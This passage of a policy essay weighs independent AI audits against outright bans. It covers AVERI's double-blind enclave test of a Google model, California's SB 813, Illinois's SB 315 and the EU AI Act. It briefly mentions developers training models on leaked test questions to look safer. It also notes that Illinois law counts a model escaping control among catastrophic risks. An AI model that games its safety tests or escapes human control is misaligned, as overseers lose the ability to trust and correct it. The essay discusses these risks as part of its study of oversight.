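They also make a large concession to AI Now. Frontier auditing still has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use, and they write that it needs a "meaningful set of safety and security standards". Until those exist, auditors will partly be measuring companies against the companies' own policies. An auditor with complete access could find that a developer had followed its rules but have no agreed basis for calling them too lax.

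That gap matters less for some harms, such as a chatbot helping someone build a chemical weapon, which is clearly unacceptable even without a statute. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is good evidence that outside testing can work before the law has settled every definition. But the proposal leaves out companies that only use AI, including most employers, and it does not aim to cover structural effects such as economic upheaval. The audit would not cover AI Now's central worry, the market power of the developers.

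### Testing a Google model in secret

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). In August, AVERI announced a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that dealt with one way companies can influence results. A developer that sees the test questions may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and make those models look safer than they are.

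AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, drawn from the reserve stock of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test worked without revealing the questions to Google or the model to AVERI. The questions and the model went into a secure enclave, computer hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The test runs only after each side has checked the fingerprint, sent in its encrypted material and approved the code. AVERI's staff graded the answers.

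*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states on Google's behalf that the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". AVERI still had to trust Google more than this suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, and in this test Google was both the cloud provider and the company being evaluated. Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. Google had not replaced its proprietary components with open-source ones, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, which it knew and accepted.

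Google and its partners published the method but no safety score. AVERI gave its findings to Google in a confidential report and took no payment, according to MINT Research, which follows work on AI governance. AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. The model was also an easy one to volunteer. It was the cheapest in its family and had been on general release for over a year, so it hardly met Brundage's own definition of frontier AI.

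The pilot shows that an auditor can set questions that the company is very unlikely to see in advance. This improves on handing over the questions, and it will matter more in 2028, when an Illinois law starts to require outside audits of the largest developers. But the public has learned nothing from the pilot about how safe the model is.

### Inspections with a legal question to answer

AI Now prefers inspections by regulators who suspect a specific breach of the law, and gives three examples. Australia's competition regulator took the travel website Trivago to court over its claim to help people find the cheapest hotel rooms. Experts examined the ranking algorithm, and in 2020 the court held that Trivago had misled consumers, because the ranking gave weight to how much booking sites paid. The UK's Information Commissioner investigated Clearview AI, which had built a facial-recognition database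 from photographs online. In 2022 the regulator fined the company more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. The same regulator opened an inquiry in 2017 into how political campaigns used personal data to target voters, and fined Facebook £500,000, the most it could then impose.

In each case the law had set the question before anyone examined the system. Trivago could not ask the court to assess the accuracy of its hotel descriptions instead. The investigators weighed technical findings alongside other evidence, such as testimony from executives, and could seek a penalty if they found a violation. None of this required a numerical threshold. "Misleading" is a fairly open term, but courts had been interpreting it for decades, and neither Trivago nor a firm it paid could ultimately decide what it meant.

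AI Now says less about the drawbacks of inspections. Inspections usually happen after the harm, and they catch only what the law already forbids. They can also be slow. A tribunal overturned Clearview's fine in 2023 because it thought the case lay outside the regulator's jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal rejected that view only in October 2025.

AI Now took its other preferred tool, the governance audit, from a 2022 report by a group of UK regulators. The institute wants companies to publish what these audits document about how they run their systems, because companies are so secretive about the part people play in automated decisions. Brundage and colleagues would examine similar records but let companies publish redacted reports.

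In New York, a governance audit could have established how much weight an employer gave to a score. That weight determines whether Local Law 144 applies, and outsiders could not see it. The audit might also have identified the manager who saw an impact ratio of 0.60 and decided to keep the software. But the city could act on that decision only if its law treated 0.60 as a failure.

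## Whether audits crowd out prohibitions

New York City passed an audit law with no pass mark, though it could have set a minimum impact ratio or banned automated screening altogether. AI Now thinks this is typical, and that such laws are "displacing structural approaches". If that is right, even a well-designed audit could do harm by making a stronger law seem less necessary.

Audits could displace prohibitions in several ways, each leaving different evidence. A company might back an audit law to defeat a ban. To show this, AI Now would need evidence that the ban had a realistic chance of passing and that legislators chose the audit bill instead. Campaigners might spend so much of their limited time and money on audits that they have little left for bans. Budgets and staffing would show where the effort went, but not what people would have done otherwise. Once an audit law is in force, an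 audit might protect a harmful product by reassuring buyers or helping the company in court. The effect on buyers is hard to measure, but the statute's text can show whether an audit limits a company's liability.

The AI Now Institute relies most on the argument that audits take effort away from prohibitions, though this is the argument it supports least. It cites a handful of reports and projects on auditing, which show that the field was busy in 2023 but not what other work its members gave up.

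### A system that works perfectly

Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who asked whether a system that executes its task perfectly would be just, also thought the research community's focus on fairness and accountability drew "moral energy away from more fundamental reforms".

AI Now would ban software that reads workers' emotions even if it were perfectly accurate, because it thinks employers have no business inferring their workers' inner states to increase profits. An audit can therefore contribute almost nothing to the argument about this software. It can contribute a great deal when hiring software scores older applicants too low, because the fault lies in how the software performs, and fixing it would remove much of the objection.

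Audits of facial recognition have helped the case for banning it and the case for permitting it. US cities began banning government use of it in 2019, after outside audits such as *Gender Shades* had given campaigners a powerful argument. But an argument based on error rates weakens as products improve, as Microsoft's soon did. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's specific approval. A year later it replaced that prohibition with a technical test, much as Gansky and McDonald feared, and let local police use software that had scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests.

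### Washington's facial recognition law

AI Now's main example comes from Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters. As calls for bans on facial recognition grew, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Kak and Myers West argue that the rules these companies backed were mild and would undercut stronger ones. Washington's facial recognition law passed with Microsoft's backing, and the governor signed it in March 2020. Its sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft.

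The law requires public agencies to report on a facial recognition system and consult the public before using it. Suppliers must let outsiders test their systems for accuracy and bias. The law is not purely procedural, since police generally need a warrant to track someone with the technology. AI Now mentions only the audits and the consultation. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium, but the legislature did not pass one.

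Much of this fits the theory that companies use audits to defeat bans. Campaigners wanted stronger restrictions, but legislators passed a weaker law backed by Microsoft, which sold the technology. A statewide ban was plausible, since Vermont barred its police from using facial recognition later that year. But AI Now does not show that Washington's legislators would have passed a moratorium without Microsoft's preferred bill. The law also left room for stronger local rules, and in June 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using the technology.

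### The federal inquiry of 2023

On 11 April 2023, the day AI Now published its report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, opened an inquiry into AI accountability. Its questions dealt at length with audits, assessments and certification, which supports AI Now's view of where attention was going. Myers West complained that year that Senator Chuck Schumer's plans for AI legislation had the same emphasis. In a remark that AI Now reproduces, she called audits "a fairly weak foundation" to build on.

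Some groups that responded to the NTIA treated audits and stronger rules as compatible. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) discusses the limits of accountability mechanisms and the regulations needed to make them work. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quoted AI Now but still gave audits a role. In March 2024, the NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent audits and inspections of high-risk AI systems. It also wanted clearer liability rules and more investment in testing, but it did not propose a list of banned uses.

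Congress did not enact the audits either, so that omission is not clear evidence that audits displaced prohibitions. By mid-2026 two members of the House had published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in *SB 813 (McNerney)*. The audit proposals may have taken time that campaigners could have spent on bans, but they had not yet become federal law in place of a ban.

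In a statement that draws on its 2025 annual report, AI Now has since warned of a more direct threat, a possible federal law that would impose basic disclosure duties and stop states from passing stricter rules. Such a law would displace state prohibitions, whatever its supporters intended. AI Now thinks weak regulation that legitimises the industry's behaviour could be as harmful as no regulation.

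### A certificate as a defence in court

The original version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have turned an audit into legal protection. The state's attorney general would have appointed private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

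In *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described a hypothetical company that puts certified software in its fleet of self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The committee thought companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they found might later count as evidence of intent. It also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards.

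Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself, sponsored the bill. The bill's supporters, who included academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly. Legal protection would give companies a reason to seek certification. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good safety standards, and the court could decide how much weight to give that. Business groups also opposed the bill because they found its criteria vague and thought the industry would have too little say.

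The legal protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature:

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence for anyone sued, except over intentional misconduct |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, but the injured person can rebut this with evidence |
| Amendment proposed in July 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

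Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) no longer includes a presumption in the developer's favour. A state agency must set up a system to choose and regulate independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney describes the framework as voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

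The first version of SB 813 is the clearest evidence that an audit law can protect a harmful product, since the bill explicitly included that protection. Legislators removed the protection but kept the system of outside assessment, so a law can have the second without the first. A favourable assessment could still reassure customers who do not know how little it covered.

### Trade groups against compulsory audits

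Trade groups have opposed compulsory audits, which suggests that audits don't mainly serve the industry. When Illinois proposed compulsory audits of the biggest AI developers in 2026, trade groups called them premature, just as the US Chamber of Commerce had called prescriptive regulation premature in 2022. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) names NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

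The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four bills from 2025 that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. One, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Legislators removed the audits and kept the prohibition, but Newsom vetoed the bill. These cases count against the idea that the industry always prefers audits as a way to avoid prohibitions. Many companies seem to like voluntary audits but resist mandatory ones.

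OpenAI and Anthropic broke with their industry to support the Illinois bill. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to conduct compulsory tests, and the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. His proposal is much closer to AI Now's demand that companies prove their products safe than to the voluntary frameworks that business favoured in 2022. But the tests would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, so they would not stop an employer from using emotion recognition.

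### What Illinois will audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reports. It is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

From January 2028, these companies must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

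Each year an outside auditor will check whether the company has complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must assess the company's internal controls, and must report any material departures from the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company publishes a redacted version of the report. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The higher fine is only 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

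The audit provisions set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The developer sets the threshold at which a model's abilities become a catastrophic risk, and it describes its own safeguards. A company could choose a very lenient threshold, follow its plan and pass the audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that some companies' published plans are too vague to audit, and wants other states to set standards for what an adequate plan contains.

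SB 315 is procedural in just the way AI Now criticises, but it's hard to identify a prohibition that it displaced. California and New York already had laws that required similar plans but not audits. If Illinois had left out the audits, it might well have copied those laws.

### Europe's bans

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest evidence that a legislature can adopt both audits and prohibitions. In 2023, Kak and Myers West feared that the draft, by regulating according to level of risk instead of starting from people's rights, would favour voluntary frameworks and industry-led technical standards.

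When the EU regulated emotion recognition at work, a ban replaced a proposed disclosure duty, which is the reverse of crowding out. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have let employers use the technology as long as they told the people affected. The European Parliament pushed for a ban, and the AI Act adopted in 2024 prohibits systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

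The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. One ban covers building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, as Clearview did. The Act classes hiring software as "high-risk" and allows it if the supplier manages its risks, tests it and documents the results. Those duties were due to start after the bans, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them further.

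The EU's AI Act sets procedural requirements for hiring software, which AI Now wants prohibited. The Act also shows only that audits need not crowd out prohibitions, and the EU is more willing to regulate than the US Congress. Still, much of AI Now's case rested on its observation that legislatures were not combining audits with bans, and the EU has now done so.

### AI Now's alternatives

AI Now wants to prohibit certain technologies, such as emotion recognition, and certain uses of AI, such as automated hiring and firing. It wants rules on biometric surveillance to cover what a car or a virtual-reality headset infers from someone's face or body, as well as identification. It also supports moratoria, which stop a use until its developer or the legislature has settled whether it is acceptable.

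Data minimisation, another of its proposals, limits what data companies may collect and how they may later use it. If an employer may not record workers' faces or voices, an emotion-reading product has nothing to analyse, and nobody needs to test it. Kak and Myers West also see these limits as a way to promote competition, because the limits would reduce the largest companies' advantage in data. They want regulators to block more mergers, and they supported a package of antitrust bills that had failed in Congress by the end of 2022.

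In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, a partial ban on automated firing. The bill, which was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September, would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relied mainly on the software would need a person to corroborate its output. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, write that no other US state has such a ban. AI Now doubts that such reviews achieve much, because people tend to defer to the computer. But the legislature passed this prohibition in the same session as its two audit laws, so the audit laws did not crowd it out.

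Other proposals also have partial counterparts in law:

| AI Now's proposal | Nearest example | What the example leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ban emotion recognition | EU ban at work and in education | Other settings, and medical or safety uses |
| Ban automated hiring and firing | California's SB 947, as passed by the legislature | Hiring, and dismissals that a person corroborates |
| Limit biometric surveillance | Bans on government use of facial recognition in some US cities | Most private uses |
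| Minimise data | EU data-protection law, in force since 2018 | A fixed list of data that no company may collect |
| Impose moratoria | Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 | Any lasting limit, since Italy lifted it within weeks |
| Use competition law | EU limits on how the largest platforms combine personal data | Automatic separation of their businesses |

In its later statement, the AI Now Institute keeps most of this programme. It asks for bright-line rules against the worst abuses, data minimisation, strong antitrust enforcement, and testing of AI systems before release and throughout their use. Testing is more prominent than it was in the 2023 recommendation to displace audits. This is more a change of emphasis than of position, since the Zero Trust framework had already included testing in August 2023. It still narrows the disagreement with supporters of auditing, because someone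 would have to check the tests.

### Enforcing a ban

Under a ban, regulators don't have to decide how much harm is acceptable, but they still have to find out what a product does. A vendor might sell emotion recognition as "engagement analysis". An employer in Europe might claim that its system exists for safety reasons. To test either claim, a regulator would have to examine the software and how managers use it. SB 947 would raise the same difficulty as New York's Local Law 144, because its prohibition would depend on how much weight an employer gives to the software's output. AI Now approves of inspections like these, in which the law already specifies what inspectors must determine.

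Bans are also awkward when one technology has both good and bad uses. A camera that detects a lorry driver falling asleep may work much like one meant to detect resentment in a warehouse worker. Lawmakers banning automated hiring would have to decide whether the ban covers an online form that rejects nursing applicants who have no licence. Goodman and Tréhu, writing for the German Marshall Fund, defend audits as a flexible tool that can make companies more accountable while leaving room for innovation. That flexibility helps in cases like the lorry camera, but it also lets a company argue that its own product is a good use of the technology.

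AI Now concedes that bans are difficult to pass. If legislators would have rejected a prohibition anyway, an audit law displaces nothing and at least produces some evidence. AI Now's best answer is that companies can later point to the audit law when campaigners ask for more. Virginia's retreat to an accuracy test fits that answer, but the European Parliament's success with emotion recognition counts against it.

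Procedural duties can also help people to sue. In *Taking Algorithms to Court*, Metcalf and colleagues (2023) argue that people harmed by algorithms seldom get far in court because they lack documents, struggle to show that they are entitled to sue, and have trouble getting courts to accept expert evidence about how a system works. The researchers look to environmental law, which lets members of the public challenge inadequate impact assessments in court. Assessments of AI systems could likewise give people something specific to contest, provided the law allows it.

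Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, so someone who reads a damning audit report cannot sue the developer under that law. The first version of SB 813 would have left injured Californians worse off than if there had been no audit, because the developer could have used its certificate to defeat their claims.
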